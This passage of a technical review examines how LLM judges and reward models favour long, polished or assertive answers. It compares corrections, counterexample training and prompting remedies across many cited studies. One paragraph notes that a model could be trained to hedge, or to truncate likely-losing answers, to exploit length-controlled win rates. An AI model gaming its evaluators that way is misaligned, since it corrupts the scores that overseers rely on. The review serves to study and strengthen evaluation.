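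The fixed deduction worked reasonably well on RewardBench but less well on AlpacaEval, where the two answers often differ more in length and the deduction is therefore larger. On AlpacaEval, the relative spread for one reward model, Eurus-RM-7b, across concise, standard and detailed prompts was 37.8% after the fixed deduction, compared with 11.8% after local regression. A developer who changes the judge, or even the questions, should refit the correction.

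### Subtracting surface quality

Length is easy to count, but other attractions of a polished answer are not. Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, try to measure surface quality as a whole, including length, fluency and an engaging tone, and subtract it from each verdict's score:

corrected score = overall score − α × surface score

Both scores are on the same scale, and α sets the strength of the correction.

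One version uses probabilities. A language model trained only to continue text gives a high probability to any fluent answer. If the model is then trained to follow instructions, the probability should also depend on whether the answer does what the user asked. An answer that gets a high probability from the first model but a low one from the second is probably fluent but doesn't address the request. The researchers took the overall score from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, and the surface score from davinci-002, which had no such training.

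The other version is for judges that return only text. It uses a prompt to get a second score from the judge for surface quality alone.

The test was LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers in which one follows the instruction better than the other. It has one set of natural pairs and four sets of adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer tends to look better. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four adversarial sets.

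| Judge and correction | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, none | 70.0 | 43.6 |
| text-davinci-003, probabilities | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4, none | 88.0 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4, best of three surface prompts | 83.5 | 66.4 |

The probabilities worked well for the weaker judge, which had scored below chance on the adversarial pairs. With the surface prompt, GPT-4 gained 7 points on the adversarial pairs and lost 4.5 on the natural ones. Whether the prompt helps a developer overall depends on how many of the answers being graded were written to impress.

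Making the correction too strong also hurt accuracy, which fell on both kinds of pair once α rose above 0.8. The researchers conclude that surface quality is a partly legitimate criterion, since people like detailed and fluent answers, and that removing its influence entirely would be unreasonable. The same objection applies to the length-controlled win rate, but it matters more here because this correction covers more than length. LLMBar also can't show how much of the gain comes from correcting for length, because its misleading answers differ in several ways.

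### A correction for confidence

None of these methods corrects for how certain an answer sounds, though a later addition to the Arena ranking comes closest. Arena had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and added tone and emoji count to the style features. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the new controls lowered the rank of expressive models such as Grok-3. But these tones measure positivity rather than certainty, so a confident answer can be negative ("This will definitely fail") and a hedged one can be positive ("I think you might love it!").

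Dubois and colleagues note that their regression could take other biases as extra features, so a developer could use it to correct for hedges as well as length. But hedges are often a sign of a wrong answer. Suppose a model hedges 40 of its 100 answers. It wins 60% of the comparisons in which it sounds sure and 30% of those in which it hedges, so its overall win rate is 48%. With the hedge term set to zero, the regression predicts a win rate of 60% for all 100. If the hedged answers lost because they were wrong, the correction has removed the penalty for the model's mistakes. A developer could exploit this by training a model to hedge on answers that are likely to lose, much like truncating the bad answers.

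A safer way is to measure the penalty on cue-injected pairs, where correctness stays the same, and then apply it to ordinary verdicts. The EMBER results for Llama-3-70B as a judge allow a rough check. Its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 72.0% when the correct answer was hedged, a penalty of 1.10 in log-odds. Adding 1.10 back to GPT-4o's hedged win rate of 22.8% against GPT-3.5-turbo gives 47%, compared with 58.6% without hedges. That recovers about two thirds of the loss but still puts GPT-4o, the better model, below 50%, so even a penalty measured on the same judge does not fully carry over from one set of answers to another.

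## Training judges to resist the cues

A developer who can change a judge's weights can train the judge instead of rewording its prompt or correcting its scores. The training set needs pairs of answers in which the longer or more confident answer is worse. A judge that favors length or confidence gets these pairs wrong, so training pushes it to rely on something else, ideally the quality of the answers but possibly a new shortcut.

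### What ordinary judge training leaves in place

Early specialised judges learned mostly from the verdicts of larger models. JudgeLM (2023) learned from 100,000 examples graded by GPT-4. Its training data included answer pairs in both orders, so that position would not predict the winner. Some examples included a reference answer and others did not, so that the judge could work with or without one. Prometheus 2 (2024) learned to apply an explicit rubric. It merged two copies of a model, one trained to score single answers and the other to compare pairs.

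None of these steps breaks a link between length and quality in the data. Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change which one is longer. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) tested several specialised judges on 17 pairs in which the longer answer was worse, showing each pair in both orders. The smaller version of Prometheus 2 got 6 of 34 verdicts right and PandaLM, another early judge, got none, compared with 31 for GPT-4o. Most of the preferred answers in the judges' training data came from GPT-4, which tends to write at length, and the researchers suspect this taught the judges to favour long answers.

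Swapping the order did improve accuracy on LLMBar, which fell from 81.4% to 76.4% when Park and colleagues left swapped pairs out of their own judge's training.

### Worse answers that look better

Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that displayed a particular bias, but they struggled to get answers that were difficult enough. Two other methods worked better. Both specified the error and relied on GPT-4's usual polished style to introduce the bias.

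GPT-4 produces an off-topic answer by turning the original request into a similar one with a different meaning and answering that instead. A weaker model or an existing dataset supplies the correct answer to the original request. For the Everest question, GPT-4 might write a polished paragraph on how long pasta takes to cook at altitude, while the weaker model gives the boiling point in one plain line.

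GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes the erroneous answer, responding to the original request but making a specified mistake, such as including a false fact or omitting something necessary. The better answer comes from an existing dataset.

The researchers discarded pairs that two existing judges got right, which left 8,504 pairs after all the filtering. They added these to 268,000 ordinary preference examples and trained Llama 3 8B as a judge. They also used the new pairs to retrain a reward model. The table shows correct verdicts on two of their tests. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't matter and each pair counts once.

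| Model | Longer answer is worse | Request lacks its input |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, before training | 8 of 34 | 16 of 26 |
| Judge, ordinary data | 26 of 34 | 9 of 26 |
| Judge, ordinary data and new pairs | 29 of 34 | 24 of 26 |
| Reward model, before | 7 of 17 | 7 of 13 |
| Reward model, after | 14 of 17 | 6 of 13 |

Most of the judge's improvement on length came from the ordinary data. Adding the new pairs led to three more correct verdicts, which could be chance. The new pairs helped the reward model more, doubling the number of length pairs it got right.

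The last column is the study's closest test of confidence bias. In these pairs, for example, a user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the text. The better answer asks for the text or admits uncertainty, while the worse one invents a summary. Ordinary preference data made the judge worse at picking the better answer, and the new pairs more than reversed the decline. The reward model did not improve. However, these pairs test whether a judge values honesty about missing information, not how it treats a correct answer that is hedged.

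After the training, the judge also agreed with human raters on MT-Bench more often (77.9%, up from 73.7%), and the reward model's overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.8% to 89.8%. But the reward model's accuracy on that benchmark's ordinary chat pairs fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. It also judged only 7 of 12 pairs correctly, down from 11, when the worse answer repeated familiar knowledge, such as the usual meaning of an idiom, instead of following the instruction.

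Zhou and colleagues, who subtracted surface quality from a judge's scores, also trained a judge on misleading pairs built from existing text. For each request, they searched the dataset for the most similar request that was still sufficiently different, and used its good answer as the bad answer to the original. In a second version, they also looked for answers that resembled the correct one. They mixed these pairs with JudgeLM's ordinary data to train Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The table shows the model's accuracy on LLMBar, in percent, after training with both kinds of pair.

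| LLMBar set | Ordinary training | With misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 71.5 | 69.0 |
| Neighbor | 25.0 | 65.7 |
| GPTInst | 23.9 | 72.8 |
| Manual | 29.4 | 39.1 |
| GPTOut | 48.9 | 39.4 |

The judge made large gains only on Neighbor and GPTInst, where the worse answer responds to a different request, as in the training pairs. On GPTOut, where GPT-4 wrote the worse answers, the judge lost almost ten points. Zhou and colleagues think that GPT-4's answers have a recognisable pattern that answers retrieved from the dataset lack.

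Park and colleagues' results show the same dependence on the training pairs. When they trained their judge without the off-topic pairs, its accuracy on LLMBar fell from 81.4% to 67.2%, but its accuracy on two other benchmarks fell by less than half a percentage point. They took the method for making those pairs from GPTInst.

It is also unclear whether Vicuna learned to resist polish. When Zhou and colleagues selected the bad answers with the highest surface quality, the average over all five sets was 47.1%, compared with 54.8% when they selected by similarity of the requests alone. If Vicuna had mainly learned to resist polish, training on the most polished bad answers should have worked best. It may mostly have learned to check whether an answer addresses the request, which is useful but would not help when a padded answer is on topic.

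### Adding a cue to the rejected answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted individual cues more directly. They searched the preference data used to train several open reward models for pairs in which neither answer showed the cue. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to add the cue, for example by making the answer wordier. The new training pair labels the original preferred answer as better than the rewritten one. The researchers added ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual, then trained the reward models further on the mixture.

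The evaluation used two measures, skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of test pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the cue. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from the majority choice of three human raters. The target for skew is the human rate, which need not be 50%. If people prefer a list to plain prose in 80% of pairs, a model that prefers the list in only 50% has overcorrected.

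Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores hardly changed. But the effect varied greatly from cue to cue:

| Cue | Change in miscalibration, in points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The improvement for length corresponds to only three or four of the 100 pairs that people rated. Nearly all of the average gain came from vagueness and jargon.

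The two increases came from overcorrection. Before training, the reward models preferred lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often, but training reduced both preferences anyway. Developers should therefore check that a reward model has a bias before training against it.

Confidence was not among the five cues. Vagueness comes closest, but a vague answer makes many broad claims and can sound entirely sure of them, so the large improvement on vagueness may not carry over to hedges and boosters.

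### A benchmark with 12 biases

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, from March 2026, combines a broad test with a training method. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers four groups of biases:

| Group | Biases |
|---|---|
| Surface quality | length, authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone, concreteness |
| Context | majority opinion, a fake sign of reconsideration between the answers |
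| Presentation | position |
| Identity | gender, race |

For each surface bias, the researchers took pairs of answers that people had already compared. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, adding the cue to the worse one and weakening or removing it in the better one. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked that the better answer was still better. This left 291 pairs for length and 351 for assertiveness. For every bias except length, they had selected only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one, to stop length from affecting the result.

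The benchmark's measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

BSR = correct verdicts that become wrong with the cue ÷ correct verdicts without the cue

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right. After the researchers add the cue, 60 of those verdicts are still right, and 6 of the other 20 become right. Accuracy falls by 14 points, to 66%, but the judge's BSR is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. The rate leaves out pairs the judge already got wrong, because those errors may come from a lack of knowledge rather than the cue. It still counts some random reversals as bias.

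The study tested 11 generative judges, which write out a verdict, and seven discriminative judges, which return only a numerical score, as reward models do. The table shows the BSR, in percent, for nine of these judges. The last two are discriminative.

| Judge | Length | Assertiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 11.6 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 17.7 |
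| JudgeLM-7B | 59.1 | 26.3 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 51.2 | 68.4 |
| Selene-1-Mini 8B | 23.9 | 43.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2 | 20.7 |

Prometheus 2 learned to apply rubrics, but it still had the highest rate for assertiveness of all 18 judges. As with the TruthfulQA pairs described earlier, the result can't show whether doubt or certainty swayed the judge.

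The researchers conclude that general-purpose models resist bias better than specialised generative judges. That comparison is confounded, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also much newer than JudgeLM and almost certainly much larger. Comparing Selene with Llama 3.1 8B is fairer, because Selene is a specialised version of that model. Selene's BSR over all the biases was 23.9%, compared with 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. So specialised training can reduce bias, though Selene was far more sensitive to assertiveness than to length.

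### How the two kinds of judge learn

The training data come from a separate collection of preferences. For each request, GPT-4o writes additional bad answers that look plausible but contain a subtle error and prominently display one surface or identity cue. For position and context cues, the researchers instead change the order of the answers or the surrounding text. GPT-4o then checks that the original preferred answer is still the best, and the researchers discard any example that fails.

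A generative judge first learns from 100 examples of GPT-4o's reasoning for each bias. It is then trained with a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which it writes several evaluations of the same pair. Each evaluation scores 1 point for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, minus half a point if its format is wrong. Training makes evaluations that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

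If six of eight evaluations reach the right verdict in the right format, the average reward is 0.75, so those six score 0.25 above average and the other two score 0.75 below. If all eight are right, they all equal the average, and the judge learns nothing from that pair about which verdict to give. The method also limits the size of each update and penalises the judge for drifting too far from its starting model.

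A discriminative judge writes no reasoning, so the researchers train its scores directly. For each request, it scores the good answer, the ordinary rejected answer and the added biased answers. Training minimises the InfoNCE loss:

loss = −log [exp(s(good) ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(s ÷ τ) over all the answers]

Here s is an answer's score and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between scores. Suppose τ is 1, the good answer scores 2.0, the ordinary rejected one 1.0 and a padded wrong one 2.5. The good answer's share of the sum is 33% and the loss is 1.10. If the padded answer's score falls to 0.5, the share rises to 63% and the loss falls to 0.46. Lowering the padded answer's score reduces the loss whether the judge detects the error or simply deducts points for length.

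### Less bias, at a small cost in accuracy

The next table compares this training with ordinary preference training and with training that adds Park and colleagues' pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Training | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, generative | none | 71.7 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| | ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| | OffsetBias pairs | 74.8 | 66.9 | 20.5 |
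| | with the cues | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, discriminative | ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| | OffsetBias pairs | 77.4 | 60.9 | 29.6 |
| | with the cues | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, discriminative | ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 |
| | OffsetBias pairs | 78.4 | 63.5 | 27.7 |
| | with the cues | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 |

Training with the cues cut BSR by about half to two thirds compared with ordinary training. For the generative judge, ordinary training alone lowered BSR by 6.2 points, and the added examples lowered it by another 9.9, for a total of 16.1. The discriminative judges' ordinary training used a different loss, which may explain part of their improvement.

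These rates combine all the biases, so they don't show how much sensitivity to length or assertiveness fell individually. An average can fall sharply while one component barely changes, as happened with length in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's BSR was 36.2% for length and 23.3% for assertiveness.

On four general benchmarks, all but one of the differences between training with the cues and ordinary training were small. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

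| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, generative | −0.7 | −3.7 | −0.9 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, discriminative | +0.7 | −2.6 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, discriminative | +0.5 | −4.0 | +0.9 | +2.8 |

All three judges lost accuracy on JudgeBench, and the generative judge lost some on every benchmark. The researchers describe general performance as comparable, which is fair for the discriminative judges on three of the four benchmarks.

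Training on a larger share of biased examples lowered benchmark scores further without reducing the bias more. The generative judge in the table was trained on one biased pair for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, its RewardBench score fell from 79.7% to 75.2% and its RMB score from 60.7% to 53.2%, while its BSR rose slightly to 11.9%.

### Signs of a learned preference against the cue

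All three judges trained with the cues were more accurate when the worse answer carried a cue than when it did not. A neutral judge should do about equally well in both cases, because the cue adds nothing to the quality of either answer. The table allows a rough estimate of how many wrong verdicts the cue corrected:

share corrected = [accuracy with cue − accuracy without cue × (1 − BSR)] ÷ (1 − accuracy without cue)

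After training with the cues instead of ordinary training, the share rises from about 26% to 47% for the generative Qwen judge and from about 25% to 60% for the Llama judge. Judges trained with the cues may therefore be overcorrecting by treating a cue as a sign that the answer is worse.

The study does not draw this conclusion, and there is another possible explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only pairs in which it could still identify the better answer after rewriting, and the rewriting may have made some differences clearer. But untrained judges lost 10 to 14 points on the same rewritten pairs, so the pairs can't have become much easier in general.

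The benchmark's length and assertiveness tests can't reveal overcorrection, because the better answer in each pair is always the shorter or less assertive one. Pairs in which the better answer is longer or more assertive would reveal it. This gap matters in practice because Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which has one of the lowest length rates in the benchmark, appears to be the same reward model that Fein and colleagues found to be biased against wordy correct solutions.

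The training pairs have the same imbalance. Suppose longer answers are better in 55% of ordinary pairs, and a developer adds pairs in which the longer answer is always worse. If the added pairs make up a share f of the total, the longer answer is better in 55% × (1 − f) of all pairs. Once f exceeds about 9%, that figure drops below half, and a judge could do better than chance by preferring short answers. Park and colleagues write that a collection of counterexamples "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction", and they advise using their pairs only alongside other preference data. They did not measure whether their judge had acquired such a bias.

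Showing each pair of answers once in each order avoids teaching a judge to favour or penalise a position. To do the same for length, a developer would have to lengthen some of the better answers as well as some of the worse ones. For confidence, the training set would need hedged and assertive versions of both correct and wrong answers, as in EMBER. Favouring or penalising the cue would then not improve the judge's accuracy on the training set.

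### Synthetic pairs and unfamiliar cues

A judge can also learn to recognise the model that wrote the bad answers. GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected answers in OffsetBias, while the preferred ones came from a variety of models. Park and colleagues suggest that learning to reject GPT-4's style may explain some of the improvement. If so, their judge might mark down good answers from GPT-4, but they did not test this directly.

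Bharadwaj and colleagues guarded against such traces in their test pairs. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the cue, then rewrote the result to remove it, so GPT-4o had written both versions. Their training pairs lack this safeguard because GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answer.

The evidence in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* is more reassuring. GPT-4o wrote the biased training answers, but Gemini rewrote both answers in the surface-bias tests, so a judge that had learned to recognise GPT-4o's style would gain little there. However, two doctoral students checked a sample of the training data and found the intended cue in only 12 of 15 length examples and 12 of 14 assertiveness examples. The preferred answer was better in 96% of the whole sample, so wrong labels seem to be a smaller problem than missing cues.

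It is less clear whether a trained judge resists cues that its training left out, because the main experiment trains and tests on the same 12 biases. The OffsetBias rows offer a rough check, since those training pairs contain polished wrong answers but do not target each of the 12 cues. Compared with ordinary training, training on these pairs lowered the discriminative judges' BSR by only about 4 points and left the generative judge's almost unchanged. The generative comparison also mixes two training methods, because the judge trained on the OffsetBias pairs learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement. Still, the result is consistent with that of the trained bias detector, which did not help with confidence, a cue its training data had not covered.

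These studies also trained their generative judges and tested them for bias on pairwise comparisons, and Park and colleagues state that biases in single-answer grading were outside their scope. GPT-4o penalized hedges much more in EMBER's pointwise part than in its pairwise part, so a developer who trains a judge on pairs would need to test it again before using it for pointwise scoring.

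## The remedies compared on the same tests

Most of the results so far come from different judges and different pairs, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Apart from the comparison of warnings, self-critique and RBD, two studies have run several remedies on the same answers, but neither tested confidence bias.

### LLMBar and an early comparison

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMBar, the benchmark used in later studies of surface quality and trained judges, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. They wanted pairs of answers in which one is objectively better at doing what the user asked. Two experts checked 80 pairs they had not written and agreed on 75.

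LLMBar has 419 pairs of answers, 100 natural and 319 adversarial. The natural pairs come from existing preference data, which the researchers filtered and edited heavily. In the largest adversarial set, a weak model answers the actual request, while a stronger model or a person answers a similar request with a different meaning. The researchers had ChatGPT judge each adversarial candidate eight times, using four prompts, each with the answers in both orders. They dropped the pair if most verdicts were right, and checked the rest by hand.

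Because the misleading answers differ in more than length, LLMBar scores can't be read as length bias.

The study's main experiment with GPT-4 compared several prompts. The rules are general instructions, such as prioritizing whether an answer honestly carries out the request. With self-written criteria, the judge first lists what a good answer to the request needs. With its own reference, it first answers the request itself. With order swapping, the judge reasons about the pair in both orders and reconciles the two verdicts if they conflict. In a debate, several copies of the judge with different roles discuss the answers. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the last column gives the average over the four adversarial sets.

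| Prompt | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.5 | 73.1 |
| Rules | 95.5 | 80.8 |
| Rules and step-by-step reasoning | 94.5 | 76.6 |
| Rules and order swapping | 94.5 | 80.1 |
| Rules and debate | 91.5 | 78.9 |
| Rules and self-written criteria | 93.0 | 82.0 |
| Rules and own reference | 95.5 | 82.6 |
| Rules, criteria and reference | 96.0 | 82.8 |

The rules account for 7.7 of the 9.7 points that the best prompt gained on adversarial pairs. They may have helped more than the warnings about length because they specify what the judge should look for, not just what to ignore.

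Adding reasoning to the rules lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 4.2 points. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning was often even more biased towards the polished answer. Adding both criteria and references also lowered accuracy on the 47 pairs for which GPT-4 had written the worse answer, from 77.7% to 72.3%, although that is a difference of only about five verdicts.

Debate also lowered accuracy slightly. Ma (2025) later found in *Judging with Many Minds* that biases grew sharply after the initial debate and stayed high in the following rounds. Meta-judge systems, in which another model weighs the judges' verdicts, resisted bias better. Adding one judge that used an existing debiasing method reduced bias in debates but helped meta-judge systems less.

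These GPT-4 results date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. They also show that scores are hard to compare across studies. Without any remedy, GPT-4 scored 73.1% on the adversarial pairs here but 59.4% on the same four sets in the study that subtracted surface quality.

### Four remedies on five newer judges

Soumik compared nine strategies, a count that includes the plain prompt. The paper concentrates on four remedies:

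- a rubric that scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth from 1 to 10 and bases the verdict on the totals
- step-by-step reasoning before the verdict
- order swapping, which returns a tie if the two verdicts conflict
- a combination of all three

The other strategies are two kinds of majority vote, a judge given a reference answer, and a larger combination. The reference-guided results appear only in the paper's released data files, so the paper itself doesn't show how giving the judge a reference answer compares with the other remedies.

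On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, the rubric alone changed judges' agreement with humans by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points, depending on the judge. A sample this size can't reliably detect changes smaller than about 4 or 5 points, so the rubric had no clear effect. The combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points, changing 69 of its verdicts to match the human choice and 23 to differ from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 7.5 points, Llama 3.3-70B gained 4.5, and GPT-4o gained less than 1.

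On 200 LLMBar pairs, reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. It had the opposite effect on GPT-4 in 2023, perhaps because newer models reason better, though the prompts also differed. The rubric lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%. A polished answer to the wrong request can still score well on clarity, completeness and depth, and only the relevance criterion clearly counts against it.

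Order swapping can help on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar because a tie can be correct only on MT-Bench. In the paper's first version, swapping lowered LLMBar accuracy for all five judges, by 2.5 to 7.0 points. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie is always an error, even if one of the two conflicting verdicts was right. On MT-Bench, people had called 97 of the 400 comparisons a tie, so some of the ties that swapping produces are correct.

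### Why agreement can rise while length bias stays

The next table shows agreement with people on MT-Bench, measured by Cohen's kappa, and the length score b on the 50 expansion pairs. A positive b means the judge prefers the longer answer.

| Judge | κ, plain | κ, combination | b, plain | b, reasoning | b, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.455 | 0.463 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
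| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.358 | 0.522 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.440 | 0.473 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.440 | 0.529 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.416 | 0.549 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

Kappa rose for all five judges with the combination, but no strategy reduced length bias in all of them. The average length score rose from +0.18 with the plain prompt to +0.30 with reasoning and +0.33 with the combination. Most of the changes in individual judges are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o changed the most, from choosing the shorter answer two more times than the longer one to choosing the longer one 13 or 14 more times.

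Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combination had the highest agreement with people in the study, 71.0%, and a length score of +0.36. A developer who chose a judge by agreement alone would have picked it and missed that the remedy had, if anything, strengthened its preference for length.

Agreement can improve while the length score does not, because agreement counts every kind of error and the length score covers only pairs that are supposed to be equally good. Suppose people see a real difference in 70 of 100 pairs and call the other 30 ties. A judge finds the better answer in 45 of the 70 and picks the longer answer in all 30 ties, so it agrees with people on 45 pairs. With a new prompt, it finds the better answer in 60 of the 70 but still picks the longer answer in every tie. Agreement rises by 15 points, but b on the equal pairs stays at +1.

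Ties may also help explain why Claude's length score rose. A judge that rarely declares a tie must choose between equally good answers, and even a slight preference for length can then decide the verdict. With the plain prompt, Claude declared 98 ties on MT-Bench and people declared 97, but Claude had the lowest kappa of the five judges, so many of its ties must have been on the wrong pairs. With reasoning, it declared only 14 ties. It therefore missed at least 83 of the human ties, but its agreement still rose by about 7 points because it did much better on the other pairs.

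This doesn't explain GPT-4o's results. With reasoning, it declared more ties (42, up from 14) but still shifted further towards longer answers. Soumik suggests that elaborate prompts may lead a judge to treat the longer answer as more thorough. The rubric in the combination includes completeness and depth, but the shift also appeared with reasoning alone, so the rubric can't be the only cause.

With reasoning or the combination, the judges still recognized real differences in completeness, choosing the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the truncation pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 88% with the combination, while Llama improved from 22 of 25 pairs to all 25 with either remedy.

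### How far to trust the length scores

One independent researcher conducted the study, and its length scores have changed once. The paper's first version reported that all five judges preferred shorter answers, with scores from −0.20 for Llama to −0.76 for Claude. The current version uses actual length to score the 16 pairs in which the "expanded" answer was the shorter one, and Llama's score went from −0.20 to +0.44.

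The two scores together allow a rough reconstruction. Let n be the number of times a judge chose the longer answer minus the number of times it chose the shorter one in the 34 real expansions, and let m be the same difference in the 16 reversed pairs. If the first version treated the "expanded" answer as the longer one throughout, then

old score = (n − m) ÷ 50

new score = (n + m) ÷ 50

For Llama, this gives n = 6 and m = 16. Llama would have favoured longer answers only slightly in the real expansions, with a score of +0.18, but would have picked the longer answer in all 16 reversed pairs, where the attempted expansion came out shorter than the original. The same calculation gives +0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.65 for Claude on the real expansions. An attempted expansion that came out shorter may be a worse answer, so some of the apparent length bias may be sound judgement. The reconstruction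 is approximate because other figures also changed slightly between the versions, which suggests that some verdicts changed too.

In the first version, the rubric reduced length bias the most, by 0.11 on average, but that figure was calculated before the scoring was corrected. The current breakdown of length scores covers the plain prompt, reasoning and the combination, but not the rubric alone.

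The agreement gains are better supported, though the paper reports in one place that two of them survive correction for multiple tests and in another that three do. With 20 comparisons, the correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 ÷ 20, the next below 0.05 ÷ 19, and the third below 0.05 ÷ 18, or 0.0028. The combination's gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash pass under both of the paper's statistical methods. Claude's gain from reasoning passes in a regression (p = 0.0009) but fails in McNemar's test (p = 0.004), which uses only the comparisons that exactly one of the two prompts got right. A paragraph left over from the paper's first version also gives p = 0.012 for a gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the current table gives 0.735.

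### Formatting, ties and cost

A remedy can also change biases it was not meant to address. Soumik measured formatting preference by writing the same content once in markdown, with headings and lists, and once as plain prose. In the first version, the combination reduced the average preference for markdown from 0.84 to 0.58, on the same scale as b. But the markdown answer always came first in those pairs, so a preference for the first position could have inflated the scores. Order swapping would remove that inflation without changing the judge's formatting preference.

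When the current version averaged both orders, plain-prompt scores ranged from about +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The preference for markdown was strong for mathematics and factual questions and weak for creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose. Some of this preference may reflect a real advantage in readability. Soumik and one volunteer judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time and GPT-4o 53%. Two readers are too few to establish what people prefer, but the 40-point gap between them and Gemini is large.

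On MT-Bench, the combination also raised the number of ties declared by Gemini 2.5 Pro from 12 to 62 and by GPT-4o from 14 to 83, but lowered Claude's from 98 to 50. These totals don't show which ties were correct. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the harm from ties separately, along with how well a remedy suppresses the cue and preserves both correct verdicts and the judge's ability to detect moderate differences in quality. Few studies in this field report all of these.

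Order swapping and the combination each need two calls per comparison. The rubric and the reasoning prompt each need one, though written reasoning makes the output longer. With the combination, a comparison cost about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude. The two judges agreed with people at nearly the same rate (71.0% for Gemini and 69.5% for Claude), so the higher price did not improve agreement.

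### All the remedies side by side

The table below shows the main results for each remedy. The rows use different judges, pairs and measures, so a larger number does not mean a better remedy. "Points" are percentage points of accuracy unless otherwise noted, and "untested" means none of the studies discussed here measured the effect.

The figures for warnings and self-critique are probably optimistic, because the prompts named the bias being tested. *Grounded but Not Immune* makes the same point about its own instructions against authority cues.

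| Remedy | Measured effect on length bias | Measured effect on confidence bias | Known side effect | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific warning | −1.0 to +1.2 points on pairs with a short correct answer (*The Judge Can Debias Itself*) | 0 to +3.6 points on pairs with a hedged correct answer (same study) | Strict instructions against citations hid moderate quality gaps (Zhao and colleagues) | A few sentences in the prompt |
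| Self-critique | +0.8 to +15.2 points on the same length pairs | +0.4 to +3.8 points on the same confidence pairs | The critic can excuse a wrong verdict, as it did on authority pairs | Two extra calls |
| Trained bias detector (RBD) | +2.2 to +13.0 points on the same length pairs | −1.2 to 0 points on the same confidence pairs | One judge became much less consistent when the answers swapped places | A second, trained model and repeated verdicts |
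| Step-by-step reasoning | Average b rose from +0.18 to +0.30 (Soumik) | Gap for hedges fell from 23.5 to 10.0 points in EMBER's pairwise test | The judge rejected more correct hedged answers in EMBER's pointwise test | Longer output |
| Rewriting into a neutral record | Untested | Untested | The rewriting call does part of the grading | 5.3 to 5.9 times the price of a single call |
| Rubric | No reliable separate figure | Untested | Models trained on yes/no items wrote much longer answers (Mahmoud and colleagues) | One longer prompt; question-specific items also need writing |
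| Reference answer | Untested | No comparison with and without one; GPT-4o still lost 19 points on correct answers when they were hedged (EMBER) | Wrong or incomplete references make judges reject correct answers | Writing or checking each reference |
| Rubric, reasoning and order swapping | Average b rose from +0.18 to +0.33 (Soumik) | Untested | More ties for four of five judges | Two calls instead of one |
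| Length-controlled win rate | Relative spread across concise and detailed prompts fell from 25% to 10% (Dubois and colleagues) | Untested | Removes credit for useful detail | No new verdicts |
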